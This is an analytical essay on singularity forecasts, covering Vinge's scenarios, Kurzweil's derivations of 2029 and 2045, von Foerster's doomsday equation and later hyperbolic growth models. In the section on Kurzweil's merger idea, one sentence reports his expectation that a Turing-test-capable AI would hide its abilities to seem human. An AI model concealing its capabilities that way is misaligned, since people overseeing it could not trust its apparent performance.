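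These signs do not distinguish very well between a coming singularity and ordinary automation, which could replace skilled workers for decades without any machine surpassing people. Vinge proposed a better sign in 1998, in his replies to critics. If builders of large systems kept treating their work as software engineering, with deterministic methods, he would bet against the singularity. If they turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology, it was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. This sign could distinguish the two outcomes even if hardware was fast in both. Vinge also made a good guess about method, since developers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand.

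Vinge also considered that the singularity might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the possibility of thinking machines, and Vinge allowed that they might be right. In that case, he wrote in 1993, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips. The world would have some very powerful devices, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

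By 1998 he thought software the likeliest obstacle, and he invented a law to describe it, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It puts the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system, E, in proportion to the logarithm of the power of its hardware, H:

E = k · log₂ H

Under this rule, each doubling of hardware adds the same amount, k. A computer 1,000 times as powerful adds about 10k, and one a million times as powerful adds about 20k. Exponential progress in chips would therefore produce only linear progress in what people could do with them, and no runaway would follow. Vinge offered the rule as something analysts in 2050 might say if the singularity had failed to arrive. He stressed that he was not presenting it as a true principle and that he had not defined "effectiveness".

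In the same discussion, Vinge ranked the possibilities as if he were betting, though he called such betting foolish. He put a very fast transition through networks of tiny embedded computers first. The second most likely outcome, in his view, was no singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complexity. His window of 2005 to 2030 is therefore mainly an estimate of when the singularity would come if it came at all.

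### Planning for more than one future

Vinge told an audience of programmers in 2005 not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. His own best-known forecast rests on a trend in hardware, but Vinge (2005) presents the singularity as only one of four scenarios, three of which follow from different things that can happen to exponential growth.

| Scenario | Course of hardware growth | What happens |
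|---|---|---|
| The Machines Stop | Exponential, then collapse | Semiconductors, on which everything depends, fail together |
| Legacy Software Forever | Exponential, then levelling off | Engineers run out of ideas or cannot manage complexity, and programmers live with old code |
| The Technological Singularity | Exponential for long enough | People create their successors |
| Ubiquitous Law Enforcement | Growth for a few more years at least | Malignant advances in software make it possible to enforce laws everywhere |

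The scenarios were meant to be useful before anyone knew which was right. Planners could watch for symptoms of each, seize opportunities and perhaps prevent the worst. For the collapse of computing, Vinge suggested encouraging hobbyists who build equipment without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation even though they would not save many lives. Steinmüller uses wild cards in much the same way. Vinge also told his audience to admit that no set of scenarios covers every surprise. He hoped only that using scenarios would leave them more flexible than relying on one vision.

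Vinge (2007) goes further in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking. He reasons that a singularity makes long-term planning impractical, so anyone planning more than fifty years ahead should plan for a future without one. He calls the early part of such a future the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, large software projects collapse one after another, customers stop demanding faster chips that nobody can use, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then fails, even though engineers may not have reached a physical limit. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts in care homes are asking where the singularity is.

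Three longer histories could follow. In "A Return to MADness", countries under environmental stress go back to threatening one another with nuclear destruction and eventually carry out the threat. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and everyone enjoys a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), Vinge thought the last of the three the most probable. His main recommendation was to found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everyone.

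He still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but an outcome can fit that description and still be unlikely. For example, if a forecaster gives catastrophe a 40% chance, the singularity 35% and everything else 25%, the singularity is the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, though the odds are almost two to one against it.

Friends kept asking Vinge whether the singularity was on schedule, and at a conference on applications of AI in July 2010 he said that he still expected it between 2005 and 2030 (Vinge, 2010). His evidence was again mostly hardware. The largest computers had reached petaflops, or a million billion operations a second, in line with Moravec's projection. Vinge added that hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one or another of the routes to the singularity, many without knowing it, and that watching them felt more like watching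 an avalanche than a trend. He thought that people knew no more than they had in 1993 about what the world would be like afterwards.

### What Hanson's symposium disputed

The economist Robin Hanson organised an in-depth discussion of Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that talk about the singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough for anyone to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied to each of them, and a two-week debate followed on an email list.

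Several contributors accepted that superhuman minds might come but denied that they would be unknowable. Vinge had compared people's understanding of such minds with a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson answered that a goldfish fails because it cannot grasp abstractions. People have general language and several sciences of the mind, he argued, so they can understand minds more capable than their own, at least in outline. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that if many independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. An economist who knows nothing about a company's products can still be fairly sure that it will avoid paying more than it must for electricity.

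Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, challenged the comparison with animals, arguing that insects do predict people in the only terms that matter to them (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and is often right. People might likewise draw a few simple conclusions about posthuman minds, and Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution could be an example. For instance, minds that gather resources and multiply will come to outnumber those that do not, whatever else they think about.

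In his reply to Hanson, Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against the view that a human-level mind can understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability, but he found the other view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect and simply have extraordinarily good intuition. He was confident only of a milder claim, that progress after the event would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress in the past. He also said he had never meant that anything would become infinite, so his singularity is not the finite-time kind that a hyperbolic formula produces.

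The milder claim is much easier to defend and leaves room for the critics' predictions, though these also have limits. The arguments from economics and selection both require many competitors, but Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be more than one independent superintelligence. A single superintelligence would face no market and no selection. Finney's butterfly example is similarly limited, because an instinct to avoid large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from pesticide.

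In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) observed that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds, and a world hard to imagine, will come at some time in the next billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that the minds would appear within a few decades and transform the world within a few more years. Hanson read him as saying that progress speeds up as processors get faster, and objected that history did not support this. Progress had accelerated for a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of economic growth. Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to have shown their effect.

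Vinge restated his basic points that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that its progress would be harder to understand, but he did not address the calculation. Hanson concluded that Vinge's opinions about timing were not part of his concept and that Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". This is a little harsh about the arrival date, since Vinge had at least named a trend and a threshold in 1993, but fair about the speed of change afterwards, for which he offered only the analogy with evolution.

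## Kurzweil's view: a trend that gives the dates 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, published the kind of calculation that Hanson found missing in Vinge's work. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when the engineering works. He therefore began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving. This work eventually led him to forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. To pass the test, a computer must converse by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person.

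### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones, so better chips speed up the work on their successors. He regards this as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage also made the next one faster. (His chart of historical milestones, which puts both kinds of evolution on one line, has its own critics.)

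Spending adds a second feedback loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.

He accepts that no single technology can sustain this trend. A method such as shrinking transistors brings exponential progress until engineers exhaust it, and then another method takes over. He counts five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019. He thought three-dimensional molecular computing would come next. Critics therefore cannot refute him just by showing that silicon chips are close to their limits, since he predicted this. But past replacements do not guarantee that a sixth method will arrive on time.

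Kurzweil tracks how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, after adjusting for inflation. Unlike a transistor count, this measure includes improvements in the design of whole computers and lets him compare modern machines with those that have no transistors. He plotted 49 well-known machines from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

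Kurzweil set out the mathematics in an exchange with the philosopher Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

V = c₁ · W and dW/dt = c₂ · V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂ · N · V. The growth rate is now c₁c₂ · N, which itself grows exponentially. (The solution he printed has t² in the exponent, which is slower than a true double exponential, but the curve he fitted to his data is the real thing.) The fitted curve is

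log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045.

The roboticist Hans Moravec told Kurzweil that this was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. One invention might halve the computation a task needs, while another doubles the speed of the circuits. Even if speed grows only as the square of knowledge, the equations have a finite-time singularity like that of the hyperbola. Kurzweil was struck by how small a change in the assumptions produced it. He kept the version in which growth stays finite as the conservative one, and has said ever since that growth rates will be extreme but never infinite.

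Kurzweil agrees with the objection that exponential growth always meets a limit, but he thinks the limit for computing is very high. In the 2005 book he estimates that a one-kilogram computer could perform 10^42 calculations a second without giving off much heat, if engineers could put all its atoms to work. His date of 2045 requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second, 16 orders of magnitude fewer. The laws of physics therefore allow far more growth than his date requires, though they do not determine what factories can make for $1,000.

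### Why people underestimate exponential change

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they take an "intuitive linear" view of history. Any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so even people who have watched change speed up tend to project the current pace into the future.

Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake whose owner wants to keep it clear of lily pads. The pads double every few days, but for months he sees only small patches. When they cover less than 1% of the lake, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, which is enough to spread them from under 1% of the lake to all of it.

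His real-world example is the human genome. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and some doubted that anyone could finish in the planned 15 years. At a constant speed, the work would have taken 10,000 years, but if the amount transcribed doubled every year, it would take only 14 years.

He is less careful when he applies the idea to progress as a whole. He estimates that its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the first 100 years' worth will take only 25 years. He gets these figures by counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end. If the rate grows smoothly instead, the century brings about 15,000 years' worth, and the first 100 take 30 years. Both versions are far from the linear guess, but it is not clear what a "year of progress" measures, and neither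 of his dates depends on that measure.

Kurzweil also writes of the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. In 2005 he thought technology was beginning to reach it. But an exponential curve has no special year, and where it appears to bend depends on where the graph ends. The lake's owner could have worked out when the pads would cover it only because he knew the lake's size as well as the doubling time, and Kurzweil likewise needs a threshold to get a date.

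### The derivation of 2029

For the Turing test, the threshold is the computing capacity of one human brain, which Kurzweil estimates in several ways. Researchers who simulated the brain regions that locate sounds needed about 10^11 calculations a second. These regions contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need around 10^14. A simulation of part of the cerebellum used 10^4 calculations a second for each neuron, which gives 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. As a cautious estimate, Kurzweil uses 10^16. He thinks copying a particular person's mind, with every connection modelled in detail, might take 10^19.

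According to Kurzweil's 2005 book, a personal computer of the time performed more than 10^9 calculations a second, and $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2025. He moves that date earlier for two reasons. Chips built for one repetitive task can be a thousand times more cost-effective than general-purpose processors, which he treats as a gain of about eight years. Computers on the internet also stood idle at least 99% of the time, and people could use that spare capacity. He concludes that $1,000 would buy the hardware for a human brain by around 2020.

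Kurzweil allows about another decade for software, which gives 2029 or 2030. In the Edge interview *The Singularity*, he admitted that the software was more controversial than the hardware. His main argument is that researchers can copy the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and by 2002 researchers had modelled at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He also points out that the brain's design comes from a genome that compresses to about 23 million bytes, so it cannot be impossibly complicated. He considered a complete understanding of the brain before 2030 a conservative forecast.

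This is the weakest step in Kurzweil's argument. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, notes that he never compares the growth in understanding of the brain with the growth in hardware or converts it into years. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputes that this understanding grows exponentially. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. At that rate, it would be only 16 times higher in 2029 than in 2005, so his date depends much more on brain science than on better programming tools.

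AI has since made great progress by another route. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil attributes its breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data. If a machine passes the test in 2029, he will have been right about the year but not about how the software would be developed. His reasoning would still deserve some credit, since training on so much data would have been impossible without cheap computing.

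Kurzweil's forecast depends little on his hardware estimate, because he expects the software to arrive later than the hardware. If the brain needs 1,000 times more computing than he assumed, the hardware arrives eight years later on his own reckoning, in about 2028, which is still before he expects the software. If it needs 1,000 times less, the forecast stays the same, because the software would not be ready any sooner. The first machine to pass the test could also cost more than $1,000, and Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations a second early in the 2010s.

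### The derivation of 2045

Kurzweil calculates the date of the singularity in a short passage called "Setting a Date for the Singularity". He compares all the computing the world buys in a year with all human brains together, instead of one computer with one brain as he did earlier. He counts ten billion people, whose brains each perform 10^16 calculations a second, for a total of 10^26. He assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each.

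| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Purchases of $1,000 in a year | 10^9 | 10^9 |
| Calculations per second bought in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s people would buy as much computing capacity each year as all human brains contain. He says this would not be the singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s, the computing bought in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, so he sets the date of the singularity at 2045.

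AI Impacts asks why the ratio needs to be a billion, and the passage gives no reason. If growth were even between the two columns, a ratio of a million would move the date to about 2041, and a ratio of a thousand to about 2036. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares the computers bought in one year with all existing brains, when he should count all the computers in use. That makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

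The growth between the two columns is more of a problem. To go from 10^17 to 10^26 in about 13 years, speed per dollar has to double 30 times, or once every five months. On Kurzweil's own fitted curve, it doubles every eight to ten months in those years and reaches 10^26 only in about 2049. The passage also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10^20 calculations a second for $1,000, which includes specialised chips and idle computers. From there, 20 doublings are enough, one every eight months, in line with the curve. So the columns fit together best if the first counts only ordinary computers and the second includes the extra sources, but the passage does not state this.

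Suppose Kurzweil's estimate of the brain is too low by a factor of 1,000, and the right figure is the 10^19 he gives for a detailed copy. All human brains then perform 10^29 calculations a second, and a ratio of a billion requires 10^38, which takes ten more doublings.

| Time per doubling | Delay | New date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months, as the table above implies | 4 years | 2049 |
| 8 months, as on the fitted curve in 2045 | 7 years | 2052 |
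| 12 months, as he measured in 2001 | 10 years | 2055 |
| 16 months, as he measured in 2024 | 13 years | 2058 |

If the estimate is too high by the same factor, the date is earlier by the same number of years. Kurzweil can therefore reasonably claim that even large errors about the brain shift his forecast by "a relatively small number of years". Errors in the doubling time matter more because they affect every doubling.

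In More and Kurzweil, More also objects that society may change more slowly than technology. Companies used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough for productivity to rise noticeably, and he expected habits and institutions to hold back other inventions too. He thought the singularity would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil replied that people were adopting new technologies faster and faster, and that their forecasts were perhaps only five years apart. More's point applies to 2045 more than to 2029, because the singularity Kurzweil describes requires huge numbers of people to change their own brains, while a laboratory can build a machine that passes a test without anyone else changing their habits.

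### A merger of people and machines

Kurzweil sees the singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. The merger would begin when people connected their brains to computers. Eventually there would be no distinction between human and machine, but he insists that the resulting civilisation would still be human.

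Vinge listed close links between people and computers as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, and he defined the singularity as the moment when any route first produces such an intelligence. Kurzweil does not count that moment as the singularity. He told More that a machine able to pass the Turing test would be a milestone but not the singularity, because it would not immediately alter human identity.

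Much of the difference between their dates comes from this choice of definition. Kurzweil expects that any AI able to pass the test will already be far better than the best people in most fields, and will have to hide its abilities in order to seem human. Such an AI sounds much like Vinge's superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil's forecast is therefore close to 2029 by Vinge's definition, just inside Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030.

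Kurzweil and Vinge also disagree about how much anyone can know in advance. Kurzweil accepts that the change will look like a rupture in history, but he thinks people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards. He adds that people will become more intelligent as it happens, so they will be able to follow changes that would baffle them today. This argument depends on people merging with machines, because if only the machines improved, people would be as unable to follow events as Vinge expected.

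In the *Epilogue* to his 2005 book, Kurzweil includes the process that Good described, writing that machine intelligence will improve its own hardware and software in a rapidly accelerating cycle. But his calculation of 2045 counts only hardware and money, with no separate term for this cycle.

### What he has changed since 2005

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both dates. It describes the merger more concretely, as nanotechnology that connects the upper layers of people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By 2045, people would have extended their minds "many millions-fold". This is not directly comparable with the 2005 figure of a billion, which compared a year's computer purchases with all human brains.

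In a 2024 interview with the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil saw no reason to change his 2029 forecast for the Turing test, although he thought a machine would probably pass it sooner. He was also "sticking with" 2045. On the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast, he again contrasted his date of 2029 with Elon Musk's forecast of 2026. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he thought that the systems of 2026 would remind people of AGI without convincing them, and that this might change in 2027 or 2028. *Beyond AGI*, from the podcast network TWiT, also gives 2029 as his date. Diamandis took that date for granted in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, where he announced a five-hour conversation with Kurzweil at MIT for May 4, 2026. One of his questions was what the world will look like "when AGI arrives in 2029".

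Kurzweil has kept the date 2029 but changed the milestone. He now says that in 1999 he predicted AGI, but his forecast then was for a machine that could pass the Turing test. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of the podcast, reports that he now defines AGI as expertise in thousands of fields, with the ability to combine insights from them. He regards the Turing test as a lower standard, since it only requires a machine to match an ordinary person. If the summary is accurate, his forecast is now harder to fulfil. The new standard also makes it harder to compare his record with that of forecasters who define AGI differently.

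### Projected and measured prices

Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". His evidence is that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when his 2005 book came out. Very few technologies have improved so much in under twenty years. He was right to expect exponential growth, but his earlier forecasts were much higher.

| Source of the figure | Growth in computing per dollar | Average doubling time |
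|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve of 2002 | 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023 | 12 months |
| Projection of 2005 | 10,000,000-fold from 2005 to 2025 | 10 months |
| Kurzweil's measurement of 2024 | 11,200-fold from 2005 to about 2023 | 16 months |

By Kurzweil's own measurement, growth to 2023 was about a twentieth of what the fitted curve predicted. The shortfall against his 2005 projection is larger. If $1,000 bought 10^9 calculations a second in 2005 and that number doubled every 16 months, it would be about 3 × 10^13 in 2025, roughly 300 times less than the 10^16 he projected, and would not reach 10^16 until 2036. He wrote "more than" 10^9, so the starting point may have been higher. If it was ten times higher, the shortfall is about 30-fold and the date is 2032. All these estimates use Kurzweil's own figures, and an independent series of prices might give a somewhat different gap.

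The pattern of growth he describes has also changed. In 2001 he was surprised that his data curved upwards on a logarithmic graph instead of forming a straight line, and he took this as evidence of double exponential growth. He now describes the trend since 1939 as a roughly straight line on such a graph, and he told Science Friday that it was "absolutely straight". A straight line means ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. The doubling time he gives has lengthened from 12 months in 2001 to 16 months in 2024, although his theory required it to shrink.

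This greatly affects the 2045 date, because Kurzweil's calculation relied on ever faster doublings. If the doubling time stays at 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second in about 2080, or 2076 with the higher starting point. Spending more than his trillion dollars a year could bring the date forward, but only by a little more than four years for each tenfold increase. The date when a year's purchases of computing match all human brains moves much less, from the early 2030s to about 2040.

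## The historical-model view: dates computed from population and economic growth

Kurzweil dates the singularity by estimating when a trend in computing will cross a threshold he has chosen. Other forecasters fit a hyperbola to a long record of population or economic output and find the year in which the formula becomes infinite, which requires no threshold. This approach began in November 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues announced in the journal *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

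### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, so that it follows an S-curve, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form larger and larger coalitions, until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition plays the game better. The growth rate should therefore rise with the number of people, N:

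dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, and they called t₀ "doomsday". They then found 24 apparently independent estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Under this formula, each doubling of the population takes about half the time remaining before doomsday. For 1960, when 66.87 years remained, it gives 2.8 billion people, close to the actual number of about 3.0 billion. It is less accurate for antiquity, giving about 95 million people for the year 1, whereas most modern estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran it backwards for fun to find when the population was one, and calculated that "Adam" would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

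The exact day was not meant seriously. The fitted date, 2026.87, had a margin of 5.5 years either way, and its two decimals narrow it only to a span of about four days, which included von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the choice of day was a joke.

### How population left the curve

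The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the population.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

For more than thirty years the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at over 2% a year, faster than the formula required at the time, so the population rose above the predicted level. Brad Willms, a Canadian mathematician, notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still above that level in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern thinks the population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. The disagreement is trivial,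 because the predicted and actual populations were both roughly 5.6 billion in those years.

The growth rate that the formula required overtook the actual rate during the 1970s, so anyone who compared them could have seen the break about twenty years before it showed in the population totals. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, accordingly dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to about 1970. The required and actual rates then diverged quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

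Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just over two children, though they expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to establish. The world average has since come close to that figure. Some governments, most notably China's, used coercion, but in most countries parents chose smaller families.

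When the date arrived in November 2026, journalists mostly treated the forecast as a curiosity. According to The Week, the demographer Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was wrong about that. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* cites MacEachern's finding that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. The same article wrongly describes the model as exponential. The model was unusual because its population became infinite in 2026, whereas steady growth of 2% a year from 1960 would have produced about 11 billion people by then, well above the real figure of some 8.3 billion.

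Writers also disagreed about whether von Foerster meant the forecast seriously. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, criticizes a new retrospective in *Science* for overlooking that the original was tongue-in-cheek and that its larger point was self-regulation. Good evidence supports this reading. Time's report on the 1960 article, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, explained that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that he had trained as a magician, never broke character in public, and at first planned to have humanity "choke" rather than be "squeezed to death". The forecast still contained a real statistical regularity, which later modellers took seriously.

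### Why growth might feed on itself

Von Foerster's coalitions were a rather loose explanation. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave a more precise one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and most later models use some version of it.

1. Every person has a small chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone else can then copy it. Technology, A, therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population: (dA/dt)/A = g · N.
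2. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each of them richer, so N rose in proportion to A.
3. The population's growth rate is then also proportional to its size, which gives dN/dt = g · N², almost exactly von Foerster's equation.

Kremer found some support for the first step in a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500, and the smallest least. The regions did rank in that order, but with so few of them, other explanations are possible, such as differences in domesticable plants and animals.

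The second step stopped working in the twentieth century, when better technology made people richer and richer people had fewer children. Capital can take over part of the loop, because a larger economy can build more factories and laboratories. But if ideas still have to come from human researchers, low birth rates will eventually limit the supply of ideas. Machines that could generate new ideas would remove this limit, because their owners could use extra output to build more machines.

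The loop also explains why economists expect output to rise more steeply than population. Output is the number of people multiplied by what each produces. If technology improves in proportion to the population, and each person's output improves in proportion to technology, total output grows with the square of the population. If the population follows 1/(t₀ − t), the economy then follows 1/(t₀ − t)². This requires people to keep some of the gains in output per person, whereas in Kremer's strict version population growth absorbs them.

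### Later fits and their dates

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted such a curve to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. In *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* he reports that it accounts for 99.86% of the variation in the data and becomes infinite on 23 July 2005. For 1973 the curve gives about $16 trillion at 1990 prices, which is very close to the estimate. For 2000, only 27 years after the data end, it gives about $560 trillion, roughly 15 times the actual output of about $37 trillion.

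Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001), in *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices*, used data on population and world output and long series of share prices. Sornette had studied earthquakes and stock-market crashes, in which a quantity often accelerates in waves that get shorter as the quake or crash approaches, so they added similar oscillations to the smooth hyperbola. Their series gave a common date of 2052, plus or minus ten years. The date is later partly because they had more recent data, which included the slowdown in population growth.

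Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, left population and money aside and looked at the pace of evolution. He listed 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, and measured the intervals between them. Korotayev later reanalysed the list. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the resulting formula:

transitions per year = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

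Each transition therefore comes after about 53% of the time left between the previous one and 2027. Panov's list dates the information revolution to 1950, 77 years before 2027, so the next transition should follow 41 years later, in 1991. The list dates it to 1990. The formula then gives further transitions in about 2010, 2019 and 2023, and infinitely many more before 2027. A different list of 27 milestones, used by Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, gives 2029 instead of 2027.

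Panov's date of 2027 nearly matches von Foerster's 2026.87, and Korotayev's reanalysis treats the two patterns as related. Bellina and colleagues disagree. In von Foerster's case the population follows a hyperbola, whereas in Panov's only the rate of transitions does. The total number of transitions rises much more slowly, as a logarithm, and the two curves require different mechanisms. For example, people reproduce in pairs, while an invention can combine any number of earlier ones.

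In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen extrapolates the growth of innovation to a singularity in about 2040. Like von Foerster, he comes from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. In his version of the loop, faster communication lets people develop and test new ideas with far less effort, including ideas for better communication. Transmission speeds have risen from the equivalent of 0.03 bits a second for a letter carried on horseback to billions for a fibre-optic cable.

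In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the American foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman (2020) improved on the statistics of earlier models. The effects of a plague or an invention persist, because the economy grows from wherever the shock has left it, so Roodman built random shocks into the growth process itself. Earlier modellers had drawn a smooth curve and treated any distance from it as a temporary error. Roodman fitted his model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and calculated a range of possible futures. Almost all of them ended in an explosion, with output reaching infinity, and the median year was 2047. He did not take the infinity literally, and he noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. He also showed that if the economy uses up natural resources, the same feedback can produce a collapse.

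### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the debate on Vinge's idea, interpreted the same kind of history differently. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modelled estimates of world output over two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth, with fairly abrupt switches between them.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
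|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 6 years | about 140-fold |

If a fourth mode arrived and brought another speed-up of the same size, world output would double every 9 to 16 days, but it would not become infinite. Hanson also noticed that each earlier mode had lasted long enough for output to grow by a factor of a few hundred. On that basis, he thought the next mode might begin within a century, although he described the evidence as weak.

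Hanson's modes fit the period since 1970 better than a hyperbola does. Growth of the world economy has been fairly steady, which is normal in the middle of a mode but contradicts a law under which growth must always accelerate. Planners would also have less warning under his model, because growth would not speed up gradually before a switch to a new mode.

His date is no firmer than the others, however. It rests on only two switches and on an industrial doubling time of six years, which the world has never reached. At that rate, output would grow by a factor of 250 in about eight doublings, or 50 years. World output now grows by about 3% a year and doubles every 23 years, so the same growth would take nearly 190 years.

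### What the infinity is supposed to mean

None of these modellers expects an infinite number of people or dollars. Kendiukhov quotes Johansen and Sornette as saying that singularities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They have in mind physical phase transitions, such as a liquid turning into a gas. Near the critical point, a formula may give an infinite value for a quantity that only rises to a high peak when measured.

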